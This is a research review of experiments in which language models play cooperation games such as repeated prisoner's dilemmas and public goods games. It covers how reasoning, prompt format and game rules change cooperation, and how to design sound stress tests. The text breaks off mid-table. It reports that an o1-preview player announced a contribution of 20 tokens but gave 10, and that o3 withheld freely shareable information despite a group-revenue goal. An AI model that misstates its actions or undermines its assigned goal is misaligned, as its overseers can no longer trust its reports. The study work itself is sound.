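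Near the known end of the game, the weight fell in two steps. In round 9, one player raised its quantity from 3.75 to 4.5, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6. In the last round, the quantity was 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5, and the weight was 0. Yao and colleagues infer that cooperation fades in proportion to the rounds that remain. Two rounds are weak evidence for such a rule, but they show that the betrayal began before the last round, unlike Gemini 3 Pro's in Affonso's games. Players who can choose from many quantities can betray slightly, which a choice between two options would hide.

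The model's choices also depended on how the prompt described the game's length. When told to maximise its profit in the current round only, the model settled on the selfish quantities. When told to maximise its total over a stated number of rounds, it changed its choices very slowly. When the prompt gave no number of rounds, it swung between short-term and long-term behaviour. Yao and colleagues say this depended strongly on which model they used, but give no figures.

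The prompt in their betrayal test may also have included instructions on how to respond. They don't say which prompt they used, but the cooperative prompt they print for a related bidding game instructs the model to match low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round. If the betrayal test used a similar prompt, it shows that Gemini Pro can follow instructions to retaliate and forgive, but not that it does so unprompted. They also report only one sequence of moves.

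### How groups of copies change over time

In the group games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where seven copies of a model could choose a group with sanctions, contributions followed four paths over 15 rounds. The table gives the share of the models' explanations for their contributions that included each kind of reason:

| Path | Models | Own payoff | Cooperation, norms or reputation | Avoiding risk, complexity or retaliation |
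|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 95% | 26% |
| Declining | o1-mini | 92% | 33% | 6% |
| Fixed | o3-mini, low and medium effort | 41% | 85% | 68% |
| Unstable | o1-preview, o3-mini at high effort | 79% | 73% | 68% |

Both the rising groups and the declining o1-mini group mentioned their own payoff in most explanations, but the rising groups combined this with talk of cooperation and o1-mini mostly didn't. In 28 per cent of its explanations, o1-mini openly mentioned benefiting from others' contributions without giving a fair share, against 0.1 per cent in the rising groups. Some of the finer categories are unreliable. For o1-mini, fear of retaliation is listed at 26.8 per cent, but it belongs to the last category in the table, which totals only 6 per cent.

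One o1-mini player shows how a decline can begin. In round 1 it joined the group with sanctions and contributed 10 of its 20 tokens. The others punished it so heavily that it ended the round with about −11 tokens. In round 2 it moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing, and explained that nothing there could force it to cooperate. It was still free-riding in round 10. The punishment drove this player away instead of making it contribute more, which can happen only in games that let players leave.

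The word "fixed" may not describe the o3-mini players at medium effort. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe in detail, all seven contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round, including the last, and one player repeatedly explained that it was keeping to the group's norm. Players who ignore the others would do this, but so would players who copy them, since everyone contributed the same amount. Adding one player who contributes 0 or 20 would distinguish the two.

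The o1-preview player used as the example of instability gave reasons for switching groups. It began by contributing fully in the group with sanctions. By round 4 it had left for the other group, where contributing nothing guaranteed 40 tokens. Later it came back because members who rewarded one another were earning more, and it made 66 tokens in round 9. It left again as cooperation declined, then returned in round 14. A player who follows whichever group has recently paid best would behave like this, so some of the apparent instability may be a response to payoffs. That doesn't explain the last round, in which it announced a contribution of 20 tokens and gave 10. Both unstable models had only one run, so their behavior in it may not be typical.

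The rising groups don't show a fallback, because cooperation never broke down in them. None of their players contributed 5 tokens or fewer in any round of the main experiment. One Llama player gave 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and 20 by round 6, while the copies it played with did much the same. Llama still contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens in single runs where the pot's multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5 instead of 1.6. It either contributes regardless of the return or contributes because the others do, and games against copies don't show which.

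### Which fallbacks recur?

Retaliation is the response with the broadest evidence. It appears in most of Affonso's 25 models, in the answers Pal and colleagues collected, and in the game Yao and colleagues disrupted, although the studies differed in payoffs, prompts and model developers. Forgiveness also appears in more than one study, but the strongest examples come from prompts that hid most of the history or may have included advice to forgive.

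Only Pal and colleagues clearly found permanent retaliation, and it depended on the conditions. GPT-4o used grim trigger at first but moved towards win-stay, lose-shift when the prompt gave a chance that the game would stop. Llama turned to grim trigger under that same condition, and Gemini did so when the gain from defecting was large. Long runs of mutual defection are more common, but they can happen without permanent retaliation. Two players who retaliate can keep each other defecting, and a player can also misread its opponent. In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the small DeepSeek model mistook tit-for-tat for steady defection, so it had no reason to test whether cooperating would work.

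Several studies have found that some models pay to punish unfairness towards strangers, though mostly in single decisions. Steady defection is well documented for GPT-5 Nano, but only in Affonso's experiment. The evidence for fixed play comes from one study of two settings of the same model. Unstable play is reported more widely, partly because changing a prompt's format can produce it.

As Llama 3.3 70B shows, a label from one test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. In Affonso's games, it cooperated in a fifth of rounds and seemed to reward defection. In Pal's test, it was the most forgiving of five models after a betrayal, but a mention of the game's possible end made it stop forgiving altogether. When it played with copies of itself, it contributed almost everything. The three experiments differed in the opponents, how much history the model saw and whether it knew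 when the game would end. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time for the same model.

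## Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning before answering can make a model defect in a single-round game where it would otherwise cooperate. Qwen3-30B, for example, cooperated in all of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning and in none with it. Other models barely change, and in repeated games two models cooperated about as often with reasoning as without. Cooperation also differs widely between developers and between successive versions of a model, but those models may differ in training, size and date as well as in reasoning. When the rules reward cooperation, reasoning about its own payoff can lead a model to cooperate.

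### Reasoning towards the selfish choice

Li and Shirado make the most direct case that reasoning undermines cooperation. Their idea comes from a 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute to a public good. One disputed interpretation is that people cooperate by instinct and become less cooperative when they deliberate. Similarly, a language model's immediate answer may reflect training that rewarded considerate replies. Writing out its reasoning first could lead it to compare the payoffs, work out that defecting earns more whatever the others do, and defect.

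Li and Shirado tested this by changing how a single model, GPT-4o, arrived at its answer. In 100 trials per condition, the model decided whether to keep 100 points or put them into a pot shared by four players. The pot was doubled and split evenly, so each contribution returned only 50 points to the player who made it. Each player would end with 200 points if all four contributed and 100 if none did.

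GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly. When a chain-of-thought prompt made it write out its reasoning before choosing, it contributed in a little under 40 per cent of trials with five or six reasoning steps and 33 per cent with 15. Most of the fall came within the first five or six steps.

GPT-4o supplied the selfish goal itself. In one trial, its last reasoning step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest", but the prompt printed in Li and Shirado's paper sets no goal and describes future interaction as uncertain. If one free-rider would end all contributions for good, contributing earns at least as many points on average as defecting whenever the chance of another round with the same group is at least one third. Defecting is the best choice only if the model assumes both that it should maximise its own points and that the group is unlikely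 to play again.

In another test, GPT-4o answered and was then told to reflect on its answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. Contributions fell to about 40 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Asking for a second answer without mentioning outcomes would show how much of the fall came from being asked again.

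### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared five models with reasoning counterparts in six single-round games. Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The other two are the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it:

| Models | Average points given away | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Contributed to public good (of 100) |
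|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47, 30 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49, 28 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41, 32 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50, 10 | 100, 0 | 64, 0 |

The reasoning version was less cooperative in all 15 comparisons. But the first three rows compare separately trained models. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and Li and Shirado assume that they share similar foundations. Only the Claude and Qwen rows switch reasoning on and off within one model, and they suggest that reasoning can cause defection but doesn't have to. With reasoning on, Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Claude still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time.

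Some of the drop in cooperation might occur because reasoning overrides a preference for the first option, which was always the cooperative one in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. That can't explain the drop in the dictator game, where the model names a number instead of choosing from a list, and every reasoning version still gave less.

The other three games measure punishment. In two, a model can pay to punish as a victim or a bystander. In the third, the ultimatum game, it names the smallest offer it would accept. Reasoning lowered punishment in 11 of the 15 comparisons. As a bystander, o1 punished in 59 trials and GPT-4o in 98, while Qwen punished in 59 with reasoning and 100 without. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished slightly more often as bystanders than their non-reasoning counterparts and demanded larger offers. The abstract's claim that reasoning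 models consistently reduce norm enforcement is therefore too strong.

DeepSeek-R1 also doesn't fit the proposed mechanism. It never cooperated in 200 trials of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which is how a player who cares only about points might act. Yet it spent 6 points to punish on a stranger's behalf in all 100 punishment trials, which earns it nothing unless later rounds follow. Reasoning seems to have made it unwilling to give, but not selfish in general.

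Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods favor competition because they grew out of programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments don't test this, and R1's punishment is hard to reconcile with it.

### Groups with more reasoning players

Li and Shirado next had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with 100 groups for each possible mix of the two models. Groups of only GPT-4o kept contributing almost everything, while groups of only o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate began at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50, because GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than o1's rose.

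Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals appear to leave out the points that players received at the start of each round. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the largest possible gain is 4,000. Including the 4,000 starting points that each group received over the ten rounds would bring the totals to 7,932 for GPT-4o and 4,740 for o1. The gap would still be large, but GPT-4o's total would be about 1.7 times o1's instead of about five times.

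Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because a free-rider always finishes a round ahead of the contributors in its group. The comparison is also confounded, as before, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning. Groups of Qwen3-30B with thinking on for some players and off for others would avoid this second problem.

### Switching reasoning on in repeated games

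The effect was much smaller in Affonso's ten-round games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of rounds in its standard mode and 39.3 per cent in its thinking mode. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. Both differences are within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6 against 31.0 per cent), although the two models were trained separately.

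Thinking did raise scores for strategic depth in all three pairs in other games, such as guessing a number when the best guess depends on what others guess. So the models became better at strategic reasoning without becoming clearly less cooperative. One reason may be that cooperation can be the better strategy in a repeated game, so better reasoning doesn't always favour defection. Another may be that the standard versions in Affonso's games also wrote some visible reasoning with their choices. Affonso's comparison therefore measures the effect of extra reasoning, whereas Li and Shirado's experiment compared GPT-4o answering directly with GPT-4o reasoning first.

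*The Memory Curse* (2026) compares direct and reasoned answers in repeated games, using the same models for both. Without reasoning, the prompt tells the model to output only its action. The results below are for the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most:

| Model | Game | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's dilemma | 85.2% | 8.0% |
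| Gemma 3 12B | Traveler's dilemma | 100.0% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Public goods | 100.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Public goods | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public goods | 9.0% | 4.0% |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it also takes a bonus from the other. With prices from 2 to 5 dollars and a bonus of 2, two players who both say 5 earn 5 each, but one who says 4 earns 6. The same logic favours 3 over 4 and 2 over 3, until both players name 2 and earn 2 each. A model that answers at once may not work through all these steps, which could be why reasoning had its largest effects in this game.

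These are the worst cases, so the average effect must be smaller. *The Memory Curse* also reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, with or without reasoning. In the group games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini even contributed more as its reasoning effort increased.

### Differences between developers and versions

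A new version of a model can change cooperation far more than switching on its thinking mode did in Affonso's games. These are the rates across all ten of the cooperation games:

| Series | Cooperation by version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
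| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, and a nearly sevenfold rise among Google's. The OpenAI figure comes from comparing a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Among the Mini models alone, the decline is still eightfold. The full-size models show no steady trend. Cooperation more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 and fell by a third between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

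Both companies built more reasoning into their models over this period, so reasoning alone can't explain why OpenAI's small models became less cooperative while Google's Flash models became more so. It may still have contributed to the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models without thinking, but OpenAI released both as reasoning models. Running them at their lowest reasoning setting would help show how much of the decline comes from reasoning.

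Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does. The published rates support this only weakly. By a rough calculation, differences between developers account for about 40 per cent of the variation among the 25 models, and three of the seven developers have only one model each. The split between the nine advanced models and the 16 mostly cheaper ones accounts for 36 per cent by itself. Those two groups differ in size and price, and they faced different opponents. The developer clearly matters, but this experiment can't separate its influence from that of the other factors.

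### Defecting without reasoning

Some recent models defect in a single round even without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a game about trusting a partner to share a profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did too, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most games and about a fifth in the public goods game.

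Tewolde and colleagues infer that reasoning does not explain why some current models defect and others cooperate. They suggest that newer models may have trained on text written by reasoning models, so even a direct answer could reflect earlier reasoning.

But every prompt told the model to maximise its own points, whereas the experiments by Li and Shirado didn't give GPT-4o that goal. Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o also wrote out their reasoning before choosing, although neither was running as a reasoning model. Only Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning answered directly, so the evidence for defection without any reasoning comes from one model with a selfish instruction. When a model already defects nearly every time, switching reasoning on can't lower its cooperation much further. Removing the selfish instruction would leave room for a difference to appear.

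### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that a selfish player could gain by cooperating. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They tried four kinds of change:

- Repetition: The same players meet again with an 80 per cent chance after each round, and they see the last three rounds. This is well above the game's patience threshold of 50 per cent.
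- Reputation: Players get new partners at random every round and see each partner's recent moves. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediator: Players may let a program choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate earn 2 points each, while one who refuses to delegate to it earns at most 1 against a player who does.
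- Contract: Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose a player who defects on a cooperator must pay them 1.5 points. Both then end with 1.5, so cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. They could still refuse to delegate or to sign.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, averaged over the four games. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

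| Rules | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population. One well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate, whereas repeating the game requires each player to work out how the others will respond. Repetition did almost as well once the less successful models became rare.

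When the models cooperated under these rules, they mostly gave their own payoff as the reason, the same concern that had led them to defect in a single round. Reasoning again made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash. When the game was repeated, it achieved 63 per cent of the possible gain with reasoning and 65 per cent without. With a mediator, it achieved 87 per cent with reasoning and 85 per cent without.

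Cooperation weakened when partners changed because players gained little from a record of cooperating. Models defected at least 80 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. When partners change, a few defectors can also disrupt many players' games, and many models defected from the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time.

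It is also hard to tell a cheat from a player who defected to punish a cheat. The fuller record should help, yet cooperation was lower with it. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly, and shorter histories did work better. But cooperation under reputation also rose when the chance of another round fell, which theory doesn't predict. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, partners also changed but cooperation was much higher, perhaps because praise and criticism are easier to act on than a list of moves.

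The newest comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), also suggests that reasoning models adjust to incentives. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous opponents and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is always the best choice, while the non-reasoning models sometimes did not. The two groups contain different models, so differences in age or training could explain the contrast. All the models in these comparisons came out before May 2026.

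### Withholding help that costs nothing

In the games so far, a model may defect because defecting earns it more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that reason. Ten copies of a model work on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other copies hold. A copy can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps the information. Each copy earns money only from the tasks it submits, but all of them are prompted to maximise the group's total revenue. A copy that maximised only its own revenue would have no direct reason either to send information or to withhold it.

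A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once completes about 204 tasks. To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the models mainly have to send what others ask for. With automatic replies, they only have to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total for six of the eight models:

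| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness to cooperate. It could ask for information and submit tasks almost perfectly, but it completed few tasks when it had to send information. It mentioned withholding or bargaining in about 39 per cent of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It seems to have treated information it could share freely as something to trade. That is a kind of selfish calculation, but a poor one, because copies that all wait for something in return complete fewer tasks and earn less. GPT-4.1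 mini, by contrast, failed mostly because it couldn't do the work.

A bonus of 1,000 dollars for each piece sent, a tenth of the payment for a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit raised that number by 83 per cent. For GPT-5 mini, the instructions helped more than the bonus, which suggests that it did poorly partly because it failed to work out what to do.

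The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues classify it as unwilling because it reached only 17 per cent with automatic requests, but in the ordinary game it answered about 95 per cent of the requests it received. The automatic version asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have received more requests than it could handle.

Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer, yet o3 came second to last among the eight models and Gemini came first. So reasoning doesn't generally make a model withhold free help. The three models with the lowest scores under automatic requests were all from OpenAI, so training may be a cause. But Yadav and colleagues didn't test any model both with and without reasoning, so they can't show whether o3 would have shared more if it had answered without reasoning first.

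## How far do the results depend on the way the test is written?

For some models, the results depend almost entirely on how the test is written. GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself in 98 per cent of rounds when its instructions came as a paragraph, and in 23 per cent when nearly the same instructions came as a bulleted list. The same change barely affected DeepSeek V3.2. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model together with a prompt. The rate can also depend on how researchers record replies. One team first reported a decline in cooperation that came largely from empty replies its program had counted as defections.

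### A paragraph, a list or a table

The main evidence comes from two papers by one team. In May, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should check whether their results survive small changes to the test. Their October study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), extends the same experiments, so it isn't an independent replication.

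Both papers use a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and ten announced rounds. Four models played 30 games in each condition. Each test changed one part of the prompt: the format of the persona (a description of the player's aims and character), the wording of the rules, or the way earlier rounds were shown to the model. The persona's instructions were to maximise long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit, adjust strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive.

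The table gives the October results for two copies playing each other, in percentage points of cooperation. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona, paragraph to table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Rules, standard to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8* | −9.0* | +2.2 |
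| Rules, standard to risk wording | +4.7* | +3.3 | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| History, largest difference between formats | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The list makes staying competitive a separate instruction, while the paragraph mentions it only in passing. This difference in wording can't explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated less with the list, because the table repeats the list's phrases almost word for word and GPT-5.2 still cooperated in 97 per cent of rounds with the table. It might explain the results for Gemini, which cooperated equally little with the list and the table.

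The changes to the rules affect content as well as style. The moral wording describes the two options as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The risk wording calls cooperation safer and defection riskier, which is backwards for a single round, since a cooperator can end with 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. People might also react to such descriptions, so if a model's choices change with them, Ye and colleagues treat that as a limit on what the result covers. They treat changes caused by the persona's format as a sign that the result depends on the implementation.

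Even ordinary descriptions of the game may lead to different rates of cooperation. The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so its rate with the standard wording was at most 80.7 per cent. In the persona test, it cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the same paragraph persona. The two tests describe the same game in different words, and only one prompt includes the goal of maximising total points. If the tests differ only in their prompts, the change in wording lowered cooperation by at least 17 points.

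The form of the history mattered least, although Gemini's results varied too much to rule out a sizeable effect. Other changes that don't alter the strategy of the game, such as translating the prompt, multiplying the payoffs or renaming a sanction, have also affected some models' results.

### Why the opponent changes the size of the effect

Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed programs: tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. Changing the persona from a paragraph to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The shift was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek (1 point, compared with 10 against the programs).

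A small change in behavior can become a large one when two players respond to each other. Suppose a new format makes a tit-for-tat player defect once without provocation, in round 2 of a ten-round game. Against a program that always cooperates, the player still cooperates in the other nine rounds. If it plays against a copy of itself and both defect in round 2, each then repeats the other's defection in every later round, so they cooperate only in round 1.

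Interaction between players can also hide a change in how they play. If a format makes a player stop forgiving defections, the player cooperates less with a program that defects at random. But two copies of the player that never defect on each other cooperate as before, because they have no defections to forgive.

Changing the paragraph to a table had a much smaller effect when GPT-5.2 played a copy (1 point) than when it played the programs (59 points). Part of the reason may be the prompt. The May paper reports how many more points GPT-5.2 earned with one format than with another against the program that always cooperates. Each round against this program earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the cooperation rates follow from the points:

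| Persona format | GPT-5.2 with the program that always cooperates | GPT-5.2 with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 100% | 98% |
| List | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

With the table, GPT-5.2 defected against the program in round 1. It can't have done this in every game against a copy, because its cooperation rate would then have been 90 per cent or below. The other player's behaviour can't explain the difference, since GPT-5.2 hadn't yet seen any moves.

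The prompts can affect how models play against a program and against a copy. A model facing a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed policy, while a model facing a copy is told that the other player is a model with the same prompt. A model could reasonably expect such a player to choose as it does, and in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, some models cooperated more when they knew the other player was similar. The comparison therefore changed both the opponent and its description. Using the same description in both cases would show how much of the effect comes from the interaction itself.

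### A known ending that the players didn't know

A few words about the length of a game can determine whether a theory applies to it. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested seven models in several games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could make promises. The first version, from March, assumed that the players knew the game would last at most 15 rounds.

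Backward induction works whether players know a game's exact length or only its upper limit, so the first version predicted defection throughout. It treated the roughly 70 per cent cooperation it reported as a departure from theory.

In the corrected version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun explain that the games always lasted 15 rounds but that the prompts didn't include this information. Backward induction predicts defection only when players know how long the game will last, so the models' cooperation would have contradicted it only if the prompts had included the length.

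Anyone who claims that a model does or doesn't show an endgame effect therefore has to publish the exact prompt. Readers need it to check whether the model knew the total number of rounds, saw a round counter, or was given other text that contradicted the announced ending, as in the final-round prompt that Teo prints.

The corrected version also removes a false decline in cooperation. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often reached the limit before it gave an answer. The program recorded each empty reply as a defection, and 1,498 of this model's 1,920 moves were recorded this way.

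With those moves included, cooperation across all models fell to 76 per cent. Without them, it fell only from 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds to 89.5 per cent in rounds 11 to 15. In the first version, Kimi K2 also scored highly for how closely its choices in this game followed the payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn that score because it mostly measured the program's default.

Leaving out the empty replies doesn't fully correct the data, because the other players were shown them as defections and may have retaliated. Ye and colleagues' program also counted a reply as a defection if it couldn't parse the reply after one retry. They recorded which replies failed, so other researchers can check whether some persona formats produced more failures.

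Wording also affected one model but not another in a second game from the same study, in which players could bluff about the value of a hidden number. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 58 per cent of low numbers under each of the three descriptions of the rules. GPT-4o mini bluffed on 8 per cent under the original description and on 65 to 67 per cent under the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", but the new versions also showed the range of permitted claims more prominently, so it's unclear from this experiment which difference mattered. The first version of the paper reported no bluffing under the new descriptions because the analysis counted missing data as zero.

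### Groups that resemble people, members that don't

Similar averages are weak evidence that models behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with models as the players. More than 600 players in a network each played a prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours at once. Mutual cooperation earned 7 points and defecting on a cooperator earned 10. Every other outcome earned nothing, so defecting had no advantage against a defector.

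The researchers tried nine open models and kept the one whose average came closest to people's, a version of Llama 4. In some games the neighbours stayed the same, and in others the program reshuffled them every round. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same neighbours, four each | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
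| Same neighbours, 2 to 16 each | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Reshuffled, four each | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Reshuffled, 2 to 16 each | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In both populations, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The averages roughly match, differing by 4 to 9 points, but some of that closeness comes from having picked the best of nine models.

The match is weaker for individual players. In three of the four networks, people differed from one another much more than the copies of Llama did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated identical players who cooperated at random at the human average rate. In two of the networks, these players came closer than Llama to the human distribution of individual cooperation rates, although they had the advantage of being set to the correct average.

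Llama also responded to its neighbours differently from people. With four fixed neighbours, its chance of cooperating after it had cooperated differed by 39 points on average from that of people in the same situation. After it had defected, it reacted to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the Llama copies with players who chose at random reduced the 39-point difference to 25.

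An invented example shows why this matters for a stress test. In group A, each player cooperates 40 per cent of the time, whatever the others do. In group B, each player cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.5x, where x is the share of the group that cooperated in the last round. Cooperation in group B also settles at 40 per cent, because that is the value at which x = 0.2 + 0.5x.

Now suppose an experimenter replaces a fifth of each group with programs that always cooperate. The remaining players in A don't change. In B, let y be the new cooperation rate of the remaining players. The share of the whole group that cooperates is then 0.2 + 0.8y, so

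y = 0.2 + 0.5(0.2 + 0.8y),

which gives 50 per cent. The two groups had the same average until something changed, and that average gave no hint of how either would respond.

### What a clean stress test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an announced last round makes a model defect. In one version of the prompt, the researcher tells the model that the game ends after round 10. In the control version, the researcher tells it that each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, which also gives ten rounds on average. Everything else stays the same, including the round counter and the description of the opponent. Only about 39 per cent of the control games will reach round 10, so the researcher has to start about 78 of them to get 30 that do.

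The control games should run at the same time and on the same model version as the games they are compared with. Results from an older paper are a poor substitute and may be impossible to repeat. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun had collected their data.

Neutral labels reduce the chance that the model recognises the game or reacts to a loaded word. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the options GREEN and BROWN for this reason. Researchers should also swap the labels and their order between games, because a model may prefer one colour or whichever option comes first. But neutral labels achieve little if the prompt gives the model a persona that looks for weaknesses to exploit. Running both versions of the prompt as a paragraph, a list and a table would show whether the effect of the last round depends on the format.

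The number of games matters more than the number of rounds. For example, a model's groups might cooperate in all ten rounds or in none, depending on how the first round goes, with four groups out of five cooperating. If a researcher runs one group with each of two prompts, and the choice of prompt has no effect on the model, there is still a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that one group cooperates in every round and the other in none.

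If the researcher treats the 20 rounds as independent, a split that extreme seems to have a probability of about 1 in 92,000 when there is no real effect. But only the two first rounds were independent, because the later rounds repeated their outcomes. Adding players to each group doesn't solve this either, because players who react to one another don't make independent decisions.

With 30 groups per prompt, a difference of up to about 20 points between the prompts could still be due to chance for this model. Treating all 600 rounds as independent would wrongly shrink this margin to about 6 points. Ye and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting each game as one observation. Thirty games are plenty to detect a 75-point shift, but they can miss a 10-point one in a model whose games vary a lot. The same problem makes it hard to call a model unstable from one group's changing contributions.

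The choice of opponents decides which strategies the test can tell apart. A program that defects only once can't separate grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, as the test of GPT-4 showed, or tit-for-tat from Forgiver. A fixed sequence of eight moves separates all four:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
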